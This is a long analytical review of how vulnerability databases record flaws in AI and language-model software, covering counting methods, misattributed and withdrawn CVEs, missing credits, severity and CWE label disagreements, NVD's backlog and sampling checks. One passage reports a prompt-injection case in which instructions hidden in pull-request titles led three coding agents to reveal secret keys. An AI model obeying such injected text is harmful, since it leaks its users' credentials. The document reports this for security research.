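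The narrow definition greatly reduces the count. Ma and colleagues found that only 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities in LLMSCBench, an earlier dataset, needed a language model. The definition may also affect conclusions about severity, since 51.2 per cent of the 41 vulnerabilities were rated critical. It is unclear how much higher this is than the share in other language-model software, because the paper gives the difference as 15.5 per cent in its abstract and 28.8 per cent in its results. The researchers left doubtful cases out of the 41, so the true number for these components may be higher.

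A keyword search is quicker. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages and reviewed each package by hand. Thirty-three packages, with 35 advisories, were unrelated to language models. Some were general-purpose libraries whose advisories merely mentioned them.

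Discarding those leaves 260 advisories, but this figure is not comparable with the 41, because Shifat and colleagues judged what each package was for, while Ma and colleagues judged whether the attack needed a model. Slow regular expressions account for 14 of the weakness labels in the 295 advisories, and Ma and colleagues cite one such flaw, in Transformers, as an example that needs no model. Shifat and colleagues' finding that AI software has no new types of coding weakness therefore applies to a much broader group of flaws than those that need a model.

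A search by component misses flaws in products outside its list. A keyword search can find flaws in unlisted products, but it misses advisories that use none of the chosen words, such as one that describes only a file-handling bug, which a component search would catch if the product were listed. Because Shifat and colleagues searched only GitHub, they also missed flaws recorded solely in NVD or elsewhere. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, avoided choosing products or words in advance by having AI agents sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, AI supply chain flaws and attacks on AI itself. This approach depends on how well the agents read the records, and it misses flaws that have no CVE record.

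This work is necessary because, as Shifat and colleagues point out, GitHub's advisories have no field for the involvement of a language model. The closest thing is CWE-1427, a weakness code for unsafe input to a model's prompt. Its history in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* begins with two proposals from 2023. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a catalogue that copies CVE records, shows the code on a 2026 flaw in Amazon's agent software. But CNAs do not use it consistently. The tracker lists CVE-2026-27001, in which OpenClaw copied a folder's name into the model's prompt without cleaning it, under the general code for command injection, so a search for CWE-1427 would miss it.

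### A library's flaw recorded against Open WebUI

Even a record with no duplicates can name the wrong product. CVE-2024-12868 named Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, but the weakness was in a library that Open WebUI used. Huntr, a bounty platform and CNA, reserved the number on 20 December 2024 and published the record on 20 March 2025 with a severity score of 7.5.

According to the record, Open WebUI 0.3.32 depended on a vulnerable version of Starlette, a Python web library, through the FastAPI library. An attacker could supposedly use the flaw to exhaust the server's memory. The record gave FastAPI 0.115.3 as the fix and mentioned no change to Open WebUI.

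There are two objections to *CVE-2024-12868*, which lists a library flaw as a vulnerability in Open WebUI. First, a flaw in a library normally gets one record against that library, which covers every application that includes it. Giving each application its own record could produce hundreds of records for one weakness. Second, the record did not show that an attacker could reach the vulnerable code through Open WebUI. It showed only that the library was present and gave no request or address that would trigger the problem.

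The second objection is the better general test, because an application sometimes deserves its own record. For example, if its developers pass untrusted input to a library function that is safe only with trusted input, the application itself needs fixing. Here the only recorded fix was a library release, which should have alerted a reader to the misattribution. Merging records by alias would not have caught the error, because a Starlette record would have a different number and the two would count as separate flaws.

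Huntr withdrew the record on 15 April 2025, after 26 days, in a batch that also covered other projects. Open WebUI says nobody told it when Huntr reserved the number, published the record or withdrew it. The project found the record on 14 August 2026, 16 months after the withdrawal. The current version had no description or links, so the project recovered the text from the version history of the CVE Program's public repository. Huntr's report page still marked the finding as valid and "Awaiting fix". Open WebUI complained to the CVE Program the day it found the record.

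This account comes from Open WebUI, which does not give Huntr's reason for the withdrawal and takes no position on whether Starlette had the flaw. The record is therefore better classed as misattributed than fabricated.

Such cases may become more common. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Daniel Larson of CISA said AI tools were finding flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects where it was unclear who should assign a number. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, AI companies that want to number the flaws they discover must check for duplicates and notify the supplier before going public. They must leave the number to the supplier's own CNA if it has one; otherwise, they can assign one after 72 hours, provided that no other CNA has done so. If Huntr had been under a similar duty to notify suppliers, Open WebUI would at least have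 known that the record was coming.

### Who found the flaw

The CVE format has an optional field for crediting the people who found, reported or helped fix a flaw. GitHub collects these names, asks each person to accept the credit and displays it on the advisory page, but leaves the names out of the files that other databases copy. *Never Emitted* (Syed, 2026) measures the extent of this omission.

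Syed examined 238 CVE records assigned by GitHub whose advisories publicly credited at least one person or organisation. None of the records included the optional credits field, although all of them included a severity score and a weakness type, which are also optional. Syed also retrieved GitHub's OSV files for 302 advisories from the same sample and found no credits there either. When other CNAs do supply names, NVD omits them because its format has no field for them. Syed traced 43 CVE records with credits to NVD and found none of the names there.

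Of 4,889 CVE records published in the summer of 2026, 46.9 per cent had credits. The rate depended heavily on the CNA:

| CNA | Records | Records with credits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 570 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0 |
| Linux | 416 | 0 |
| Red Hat | 143 | 82 |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 434 |
| WPScan | 342 | 342 |

An empty credits field can mean that no outsider was involved, that the finder declined credit or that the CNA did not pass the name on. Only the last is possible for the 238 GitHub records, since their advisories publish the names. A study that used this field to learn who finds AI vulnerabilities would largely measure how CNAs fill it in. Credit is also recorded unevenly for OpenClaw's flaws. The copy of CVE-2026-27524 kept by GCVE (2026) links to an advisory from VulnCheck and credits tdjackey as the finder. GitHub's advisory for CVE-2026-41397 credits AntAISecurityLab in ordinary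 text, which a program looking for a credits field would miss.

A user reported the gap to GitHub in January 2023. A staff member replied that including credits in the files would have made the project two to three times as much work. Syed does not accuse GitHub of deliberately withholding names, since an export tool that nobody had updated would also leave them out. Syed has a personal interest, being named on CVE records, but the scripts and raw data are public. Researchers who need the names can get them from GitHub's API.

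### Flaws without a CVE record

OpenClaw published more than 200 GitHub advisories within three weeks of going viral in early 2026. Many lacked CVE numbers, which VulnCheck's customers were asking for. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that VulnCheck therefore called "dibs" on 170 advisories at once. An organisation calls dibs to tell other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) that it intends to examine a flaw and may assign it a number. CVE Board minutes describe the practice as an experiment to prevent conflicts between CNAs with overlapping remits.

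MITRE objected that dibs applied to a particular vulnerability and could not be used to mark a whole supplier as "hot". VulnCheck had also contacted two OpenClaw maintainers. One did not respond, and the other wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." VulnCheck conceded that a mass request was probably the wrong format, but it continued to assign CVE numbers to individual flaws. In June 2026, for example, it published CVE-2026-53832 (copy at GCVE, 2026).

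By 10 March, OpenClaw's security page listed 255 advisories. A day later, the copy of Gamblin's tracker listed 81 published CVE records in a table, although the heading gave the total as 11. Of the 81, 46 were dated 5 March. If the table was complete, a study based only on CVE records would have missed about two-thirds of the advisories. Advisories alone would not have been enough either. The flyingpenguin blog post *OpenClaw is Cooked* combines 39 advisories that had CVE numbers, 74 that did not, and six CVE records that had no advisory text. A count of OpenClaw's flaws therefore needs a date and a list of the databases used.

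Security specialists disagreed about whether the missing CVE numbers mattered. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at CIRCL, asked why anyone needs a CVE number when a public GitHub advisory already exists. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore agreed that other identifiers may be the future, but said that many organisations still ignore anything without a CVE number. A researcher can identify a flaw well enough by its GitHub number, but a company whose scanner matches only CVE numbers will miss it. A flaw with either kind of number may already have been fixed, and Gamblin added the fixed versions to the tracker after readers warned that people could mistake the advisory count for a count of unpatched flaws.

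Some AI flaws have neither a CVE record nor an advisory. The security researcher Aonan Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, hijacked three AI agents that work on GitHub projects: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan used prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the agents read, such as the title of a proposed code change. The agents followed them and revealed secret keys.

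All three companies confirmed the findings and paid bounties, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic received the report in October 2025, raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, paid $100 in November and added to the security advice in its documentation. GitHub first called the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, but later paid $500. Google paid $1,337, and GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

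CNAs had already published records for similar flaws in OpenClaw, including one in which text in a Slack channel's description reached the model's instructions. The lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents, which The Next Web suggests is partly why the vendors stayed quiet, is therefore a weak excuse. The lack of a complete fix is a more serious difficulty. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added protective prompts and Anthropic had blocked one tool, but that both agents kept the broad access that made the attack dangerous. A CVE record could still have warned people using older versions. Without one, a researcher can find these flaws only through news reports and the finder's blog post, and merging databases will not reveal that they are missing.

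### Whether a model should have CVE records

Guan's attacks exploited a weakness of language models, but the affected products were applications built around them. The CVE Program has been working out where such flaws belong. It has had an AI working group since August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, and CVE Board minutes report that the group drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products. The group concluded that most problems arise in the applications, not the models.

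NVIDIA argues for the same division in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. Before giving a model a CVE number, it would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no in almost all cases. A model that responds badly to a hostile prompt is still calculating an output from its input as designed, and nearly every other model has the same weakness. If a malicious model file runs code while loading, the fault is in the file format or the software that loads it.

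NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. That flaw is attributed to the application that failed to clean the query, not to the database. The comparison is imperfect because language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. Databases can do so with parameterised queries, which let an application's developer remove the flaw completely, whereas a developer using a language model can only limit the damage that a hijacked model can do. NVIDIA's position still has some support, since Guan's main criticism was that the agents had more access than they needed, and only the application's developer can change that.

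Other companies emphasise what the CVE system does not cover. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that attacks such as poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data, do not fit a system built around software flaws and patches, and that vulnerability sharing has to expand to cover them. Zafran contends that the lack of identifiers delays fixes after vulnerabilities are discovered. Both companies sell security products, and NVIDIA supplies the AI industry, so all three have a commercial interest in the outcome.

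StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* reports that CISA recommended something like the CVE system for flaws in AI models. StackAware objects that CVE records already create too much noise and that AI systems do not always give the same output. Variable output does not rule out such a system, since some ordinary software flaws appear only when two operations happen to overlap, and those get CVE IDs too. A record for a model could state how often an attack succeeded over many attempts.

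The noise objection is stronger because it depends on what a user could do with the record. If a prompt trick works on almost every model, a separate record for each would repeat the same warning without offering a fix. But a downloadable model with a deliberate backdoor is a particular file that users can identify and replace, and NVIDIA accepts that it may warrant a CVE number. The hardest cases fall between these two, such as a harmful behaviour that appears in only one release and that the developer removes by retraining. A CVE number would help users of that release, which satisfies NVIDIA's second question, but they might still disagree about whether the model had broken a security guarantee.

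## Checking severity scores, weakness types and affected versions

A list of real, distinct flaws in the right products can still mislead a study if details in the records are wrong. Research relies most on the severity score, the weakness type and the affected versions. Different organisations supply these details, and each detail needs its own kind of check.

### Severity scores

A severity score may come from the CNA, CISA or NVD, and until recently NVD usually calculated its own even when the CNA had supplied one. A CVSS 3.1 score combines eight judgments. Four are whether the attack needs network or local access, how complex it is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to take part. Three cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the last is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component.

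CVE-2019-5736 shows how much one judgment can matter. It is a flaw in runC, a program that starts containers (isolated environments for running software), and it lets an attacker inside a container overwrite runC on the host machine. NVD judged that the attack needs local access and a user's participation, is simple, requires no privileges and does severe damage beyond the container. The damage judgments give an impact value of 6.05. The formula then multiplies 8.22 by a weight for each judgment about the attack:

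8.22 × 0.55 (local access) × 0.77 (low complexity) × 0.85 (no privileges) × 0.62 (user takes part) = 1.83

Because the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, CVSS multiplies the sum of the impact and exploitability scores by 1.08. NVD's ratings give 1.08 × (6.05 + 1.83) = 8.51, which CVSS rounds up to 8.6. Red Hat gave the same ratings except for attack complexity, which it rated high instead of low. This reduces the complexity weight from 0.77 to 0.44 and the final score to 7.7.

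Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, collected the judgments of four organisations on this flaw and asked two analysts who had carried out the attack for theirs. The formula gives these scores:

| Source | Complexity | Privileges required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
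| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| The two analysts | Low | High | 7.7 |

Red Hat and the analysts reach the same score for different reasons, so comparing only the scores would miss their disagreement. All these scores fall in the "High" band, from 7.0 to 8.9, but in other cases one judgment changes the band. For example, a remote attack that needs no privileges and does severe damage within one component scores 9.8 ("Critical") if it needs no action from the victim, but 8.8 ("High") if the victim has to click a link.

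Such disagreements are common. Zhang and colleagues analysed 43,997 records from before February 2025 that both NVD and a CNA had scored, and the two scores differed in 26,931 (61 per cent). For 194 of 266 CNAs, the median record differed from NVD's version in at least one judgment. Oracle and NVD disagreed on only five judgments across 335 records, whereas VulDB and NVD disagreed about confidentiality alone in 3,896 of 4,742. When they differed from NVD, vendors tended to score about 1.2 points higher and research organisations about 1.1 points lower. But the factors in the study explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in the size of the gap, so researchers cannot convert one organisation's scores into another's by adding or subtracting a point.

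A single CNA can also be inconsistent. Microsoft has published 291 groups of records with identical descriptions, and its severity judgments differed within 207 of them. Some of these differences are legitimate, because CNAs write descriptions from templates and different vulnerabilities can share one. For example, CVE-2024-28907 and CVE-2024-30007 have the same description, but the first has a CWE label for unsafe handling of file links and the second has one for poor management of privileges. When Zhang and colleagues also required records in a group to share a CWE label and product, 159 groups remained, and Microsoft's judgments still differed in 75. NVD's judgments differed in 62 of the same 159, so relying on NVD alone would have removed only some of the inconsistency.

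Zhang and colleagues argue that some divergence is correct. A Linux distributor may enable SELinux, a feature that restricts what programs can do, by default. An attack may then be harder on that distribution than on the original software, so the distributor's lower score is right for its own users. The argument is sound, but it may apply to few cases. The researchers assigned causes to 12 example records and attributed only the runC flaw to a difference of this kind. They attributed five records to descriptions with too little detail and five to unequal access to information, with some records in more than one group.

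Even people with the same training and documents often disagree. For the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), three cybersecurity specialists scored 69 randomly chosen vulnerabilities, with two specialists scoring each one. The two agreed on all eight judgments for only eight of the vulnerabilities. NIST responded that its analysts train for several months and double-check every score. This may make them more consistent with each other, but they still see only public documents.

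The gap between NVD's scores and the CNAs' appears to have narrowed since 2025. The share of CNAs whose median record differed from NVD's fell from 48 to 16 per cent, but this measure counts a record as agreement if only the CNA scored it. In June 2025 NIST adopted a policy of not rescoring records that already had a score, though it did not follow the policy consistently. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect NVD scoring fewer of the records that CNAs had already scored.

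To check a sample, two people should score each flaw from its advisory and fix before they look at the published score, then compare the eight judgments one by one. They should also note whether a disagreement crosses a cut-off the study uses, such as 9.0 for critical flaws. A study that takes scores from several organisations needs a fixed rule for choosing between them, because using whichever score is available mixes their scoring habits.

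### Weakness types

One record may have CWE labels from the CNA, CISA and NVD. MITRE, which maintains the list of labels, asks for the most specific one that describes the cause of the flaw. An analyst who reads only the record's description may choose a label that describes the effect instead.

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, audited the labels of 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2026, all with a public fix on GitHub. They did not train their tool on NVD's labels, since it would have learned the errors they wanted to find. The audit had three steps:

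1. A language model read the description, advisory, fix and code, and summarised the cause, the conditions for an attack and the security rule that the code broke. It then chose the best match among 842 labels that MITRE allows for this purpose.
2. Where that choice differed from the published label, a model from another company judged whether the published label was still defensible.
3. Two researchers read the evidence for every record whose label the second model had rejected.

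| Outcome of the first two steps | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The labels match exactly | 7,732 | 49.7% |
| The labels overlap in meaning | 3,890 | 25.0% |
| The published label is a defensible alternative | 990 | 6.4% |
| The published label is right and the tool is wrong | 2,380 | 15.3% |
| The evidence contradicts the published label | 564 | 3.6% |

More than 2,500 records have broad labels that MITRE discourages or prohibits. The tool could never choose these labels, so its exact match rate of 49.7 per cent does not mean that half the labels are wrong. The researchers confirmed 434 of the 564 rejected labels as errors, or 2.8 per cent of all the records.

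The true rate is probably somewhat higher. In a validation test, the second model caught 42 of 50 known errors and wrongly rejected one of 50 correct labels. If it missed the same share in the full audit, the real number of errors would be about 517, or 3.3 per cent. It also never examined records where the tool's label exactly matched the published one, though both could be wrong. The first model chose the right label for 85 of 100 test records, but these were probably easier than average, because Nong and colleagues had kept only records whose labels two of them considered clearly correct.

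The most common error, in 23 per cent of the confirmed cases, was labelling a consequence as the cause. Another 21 per cent had the wrong label within the right family. CVE-2022-1160, in the text editor Vim, is labelled as a write past the end of a block of memory, but AddressSanitizer's output shows a read, and the fix adds a character that stops the read in time. Researchers can avoid some confusion by grouping labels into families, mainly when the labels are too broad. In 80.5 per cent of the confirmed errors, the right label belonged to a different family.

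Nong and colleagues found that, of the information in a record, the CNA that assigned the CVE number best predicted the quality of the label, ahead of the year, severity and programming language. Among the 15 CNAs with the most records, the exact match rate ranged from 39 per cent for Red Hat to 84 per cent for Wordfence. Part of this gap may arise because CNAs handle different kinds of flaws. Wordfence specialises in the website software WordPress, where cross-site scripting is common, and 89 per cent of labels for that weakness matched in the audit. The comparison of CNAs does not adjust for such differences.

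The CNA also predicts how specific a label is better than it predicts whether the label is wrong. The audit rejected between 2 and 5 per cent of labels for most of the larger CNAs. It rejected none of Wordfence's 79 labels, but a sample of that size could contain no errors even if the true error rate were 3.6 per cent.

Researchers should record who assigned each weakness label as well as who assigned the CVE number. In CVE-2024-25639, a flaw in an AI chat application, a malicious document could get the model to produce a script, which the application then displayed without sanitizing it. The CNA correctly gave the record two labels for cross-site scripting. NVD added a third, for command injection, although the attack runs no system command. A study of command injection in AI software would wrongly include this flaw, and sorting records by CNA would not reveal the error because NVD supplied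 the wrong label.

Something similar happened to CVE-2024-42477, a flaw in llama.cpp, a program for running language models. The record was published on 12 August 2024 with the right label, for reading beyond a block of memory. Three days later NVD added the label for a memory leak, which means failing to release memory after use. The flaw can leak the contents of memory to an attacker, which is a different problem.

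The audit rejected 1.5 per cent of the labels for the machine-learning library TensorFlow, 1 per cent for OpenClaw and 2.2 per cent for records from Huntr's AI programme, compared with 3.6 per cent overall. The cases above therefore do not show that labels for AI software are unusually poor. Many labels in these three groups were still too broad, with exact match rates between 44 and 54 per cent.

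A reader checking a label should open the fix and work out what the old code did wrong before looking at the published label. It helps to record "too broad" separately from "wrong", since the audit found far more labels that were too broad than labels that were wrong.

### Affected versions

The CNA usually gives a range of affected versions, and turning it into NVD's machine-readable list takes analysts longer than any other part of enrichment. They may have to create names for products and releases missing from NVD's dictionary.

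The correct range of affected versions depends on when the flaw entered the code and when each line of releases received the fix. In *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 automated tools for identifying this range on 1,128 vulnerabilities in nine C and C++ projects. For each vulnerability, two annotators traced the faulty code to the change that introduced it and marked every release between that change and the fix as affected. They initially disagreed on 134 cases (11.9 per cent), which a third annotator helped to settle.

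Six of the tools follow a project's change history backwards from the fix, and the other six search old versions for code that resembles the flaw. The best tool produced exactly the right set of versions for 44.9 per cent of the vulnerabilities, and the best combination of tools reached 55 per cent. The test is strict, since a single wrong version counts as a failure. When each version is judged separately, about 79 per cent of those the best tool marked as affected were correct, and it found about 77 per cent of all affected versions. The annotators also worked backwards through the change history, which may have favoured tools that do the same.

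Chen and colleagues measured the tools and did not check the ranges in NVD. Their results still help explain why ranges go wrong, because a person faces many of the same difficulties:

- **The fix only adds code.** If a developer repairs a flaw by adding a missing check, there is no deleted line whose history would show when the flaw began. About 21 per cent of the fixes were of this kind.
- **The fix changes several files.** Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the flaw. Chen and colleagues found unrelated changes in 20 of 50 fixes that touched several files, compared with seven of 50 confined to one file.
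- **The faulty line is older than it looks.** The last change to a line may only have moved or reformatted it. In 30 of 100 cases, finding the origin took more than one step back through the history.
- **The project maintains several lines of releases.** Suppose developers fix a flaw in version 3.4 and copy the fix to version 2.9.8. The range "all versions before 3.4" then wrongly includes 2.9.8.

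Linux accounts for 717 of the 1,128 vulnerabilities, and its many parallel releases make the task harder. Much AI software is written in Python and may have a simpler history, so these success rates may not apply to it.

A reader can check a range of affected versions without testing every version. For each line of releases, they can inspect the last version before the range, the first and last versions inside it, and the first version after it. Only the two versions inside the range should contain the faulty code. This check would catch most wrong boundaries, but it would miss a release in the middle of the range that developers had fixed separately.

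### Records without enrichment

Before 2024, NVD's analysts generally kept up with new records. In February 2024 the contract for their work lapsed, and enrichment almost stopped. In an April update on its *National Vulnerability Database* page, NIST acknowledged a growing backlog, which it attributed partly to the rising number of vulnerabilities and partly to a change in support from other agencies. In a May update it announced a new contract and said it expected to clear the backlog by the end of the fiscal year in September. In November it admitted that this estimate had been optimistic.

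NIST's target was never realistic. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General calculated that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 records a month to meet it, but NIST never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, even though NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any previous year.

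According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), NIST began selecting which records to enrich in April 2026. It gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined under a US executive order on cybersecurity. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA had supplied one. If a record changes after enrichment, NIST analyses it again only when it knows the change affects NIST's own data.

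NIST moved all backlogged records published before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled", but did not say in its announcement how many there were. The backlog exceeded 27,000 at the end of 2025 and was still growing, so the number was probably somewhat higher. Researchers can get a current count from the status field in NVD's data. Older downloads may include the status "Deferred", which NIST used in 2025 for a different group of records. It has since moved those records to "Modified After Enrichment".

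The number of records without enrichment has probably risen since April. The inspector general projected just over 60,000 new vulnerabilities for 2026, but the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). At its 2025 pace, NIST could enrich fewer than half of those vulnerabilities. In August, it asked for public input on modernising the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

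None of the three priorities mentions AI. A flaw in an AI product qualifies if attackers exploit it or federal agencies use the product. Otherwise, the product must be critical software, which NIST defined in 2021 mainly by elevated privileges and direct access to computers or networks. An agent that runs commands on its owner's computer arguably fits this definition, but a library for building chatbots may not. Many records for AI libraries will therefore probably remain unscheduled, although NIST has not published a breakdown by type of software.

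Such records often still have a severity score and a weakness type from the CNA or CISA, but the list of affected products is harder to replace. CISA stopped producing these lists in December 2024, partly because they took so long to prepare, and NIST is now the only government source for them. A search of NVD's product fields like the one by Ma and colleagues would probably miss a larger share of records from after April 2026. The package names and version ranges in GitHub's database and OSV can fill some of this gap. Anyone can also email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and NIST will schedule the work if it has the resources.

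### How many records to check by hand

A researcher who does not know the error rate in a dataset can estimate it from a random sample:

1. Remove duplicates and withdrawn records, then draw the sample at random from what remains. To compare CNAs, draw a separate sample for each.
2. Write down what counts as an error before looking at any records, including how to treat labels that are too broad.
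3. Have two people check each record independently and a third settle their disagreements. Report how often the first two disagreed.
4. Calculate the error rate with a 95 per cent interval.

Assuming an error rate of 50 per cent is the cautious way to choose a sample size, because that rate requires the most records. A margin of 10 percentage points either way requires 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1², or about 96 records, and a margin of five points requires 385. Small datasets need fewer. For the 260 AI advisories that Shifat and colleagues kept, a 10-point margin requires 96 / (1 + 95/260), or 71.

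For the result, the Wilson interval is a good choice because it works even when errors are rare. If *p* is the share of errors in a sample of *n* records and *z* is 1.96, the limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The same formula works for any share, including the inspector general's test, in which pairs of specialists agreed on 8 of 69 vulnerabilities. Here *p* is 0.116, and the formula becomes (0.144 ± 0.081) / 1.056. The interval runs from 6 to 21 per cent, so the sample was small but large enough to show that full agreement was uncommon. For errors in a database, typical results would be:

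| Records checked | Errors found | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 3.7% |
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 1.0 to 8.5% |
| 100 | 12 | 12% | 7.0 to 19.8% |
| 400 | 11 | 2.8% | 1.5 to 4.9% |
| 400 | 48 | 12% | 9.2 to 15.6% |

A sample of a hundred records is enough to tell whether errors are rare or common, but it is too small to measure a rate as low as the 2.8 per cent in the CWE audit. At that rate, about 6 per cent of such samples would contain no errors.

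The interval around the error rate covers only the uncertainty from randomly sampling records. If the checkers cannot decide whether some records are correct, they should calculate the error rate twice, once counting those records as correct and once as wrong.

The time needed to check a record depends on the field. Participants in Nong and colleagues' study took a median of 4.2 minutes to choose a weakness label, so one person could check 400 in about 28 hours. Chen and colleagues needed about half an hour per vulnerability to establish the affected versions, so 100 would take about 50 hours. For most studies, 400 weakness labels and 100 version ranges would be a reasonable compromise.

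## Finding out where an error has been copied

Checking records by hand corrects only one dataset, and the same error may remain on many other sites because a database that has copied a CVE record does not automatically receive later changes to it. This is most misleading when a CNA withdraws a record, since a reader who still finds the flaw listed on five sites may think five organisations have confirmed it.

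Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from Open WebUI, the project named in the misattributed CVE-2024-12868. In July 2026 it began contacting databases that still listed withdrawn records about its software, and it keeps a public page on each one.

### How an error outlives its correction

The simplest cause is a one-time import. CVE-2025-63391 was a record of an alleged flaw that let anyone read Open WebUI's configuration data without logging in. According to Open WebUI's *Vulmon*, the search site Vulmon last updated its page for the record on 19 December 2025, a day after publication. MITRE rejected the record on 29 June 2026, but in August Vulmon still presented the flaw as current.

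Even a database that fetches updates can miss one. INCIBE-CERT, Spain's national response centre, updated eight of nine withdrawn records on the days their CNAs withdrew them. Open WebUI's *INCIBE-CERT* shows that the ninth, CVE-2025-15603, had not changed since 29 April, so INCIBE-CERT missed VulDB's rejection on 18 June. The commercial site CVEdetails had the same April date on its copy, according to Open WebUI's *CVEdetails*. Both sites may have imported the same upstream change and then missed the next one.

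A database entry can show a recent date and still lack the correction. OSV modified its entry for CVE-2026-51302, one of the fabricated SQLite records, 13 hours after MITRE rejected the record, but the entry still described the flaw as real and rated it 7.5. Vulners, a vulnerability search engine, put the date of MITRE's rejection on its entry for CVE-2025-63391 and labelled the entry "Current", yet showed the flaw as live. Open WebUI's *Vulners* also reports that, for CVE-2025-15603, Vulners had the right status in its data interface but not on its website, so a person using a browser and a person using a script could get different answers on the same day.

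Other sites record the withdrawal only as text and still show a score or severity rating. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51261* (2026) has the rejection notice in the description and "9.80 CRITICAL" below it. Averlon's *CVE-2026-51290* has the notice as its title but gives a score of 10. Rapid7 added the notice to its entry for CVE-2025-15603 between 23 July and 8 August 2026 but kept the severity rating, according to Open WebUI's *Rapid7*. Anyone reading these pages can see the contradiction, but a script that sorts flaws by score will miss it because it reads only the number.

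The official record does not have this problem. The copy of CVE-2025-63391 kept by GCVE (2025) has a separate state field with the value "REJECTED", a date of rejection, and no scores in the part from NVD, so any program can detect the withdrawal at the source. But NVD last changed its entry on 15 October 2026, so it may have kept the old score for some time after June.

Withdrawing a CVE record can raise the score that a site displays. OpenCVE's change history for CVE-2026-51302 shows the score rising from 9.8 to 10.0 after the rejection notice replaced the description. The 10.0 matches Red Hat's first rating, which Red Hat had already lowered to 7.6. OpenCVE's software probably used the only score remaining after CISA's was removed.

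Some sites also calculate their own scores, which do not disappear when the original score does. In August, Vulmon gave CVE-2025-63391 a "VMScore" of 850 beside the CVSS score of 7.5. Vulners gave CVE-2025-15603 an "AI Score" of 5.3 (medium), although VulDB had rated that flaw low before withdrawing it. The AI Score for CVE-2025-63391 was 6.9, slightly below the CVSS score, so a site's own score is not always higher than the original.

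Many companies also use EPSS scores from FIRST, an association of incident response teams. Each score estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 8 August CVEdetails still showed an EPSS score of 24.46 per cent for CVE-2024-7959, which Huntr had withdrawn three weeks earlier. That score was in roughly the 98th percentile, so any company that patches in order of EPSS would have put the flaw near the top of its list. The record concerned a version of Open WebUI from July 2024, and the project had tagged 128 releases since.

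Some sites give advice about withdrawn flaws. For CVE-2025-29446, the security company Positive Technologies advised restricting access to one of Open WebUI's functions until a patch was available, but Open WebUI's *Positive Technologies (dbugs)* points out that no patch is coming. The Positive Technologies entry also links to four Telegram posts and two Twitter posts that announced the flaw, which nobody is likely to revise. Vulners applied CVE-2025-63391 to other developers' packages because they depend on Open WebUI, so a small add-on such as openwebui-token-tracking was given a warning about a flaw that MITRE had withdrawn.

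### Open WebUI's audit of eight databases

On 30 October 2026, Open WebUI looked up all 26 rejected CVE records about its software in eight databases. Open WebUI's *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases* gives these results:

| Database | Active | Rejected | Not listed | Scores still on the rejected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies | 26 | 0 | 0 | No rejected entries |
| Vulmon | 20 | 6 | 0 | Not reported |
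| SentinelOne | 9 | 5 | 12 | Not reported |
| INCIBE-CERT | 1 | 25 | 0 | CVSS on all 25 |
| Rapid7 | 0 | 26 | 0 | EPSS on all 26, CVSS on one |
| BaseFortify | 0 | 26 | 0 | CVSS and EPSS on most |
| **Six databases** | **56** | **88** | **12** | |
| CVEdetails | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Bot protection blocked the check |
| Vulners | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Bot protection blocked the check |

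Six databases with 26 records each could have held 156 entries. SentinelOne did not list 12 of the records, which leaves 144 entries. Of these, 56 (about 39 per cent) still appeared as active.

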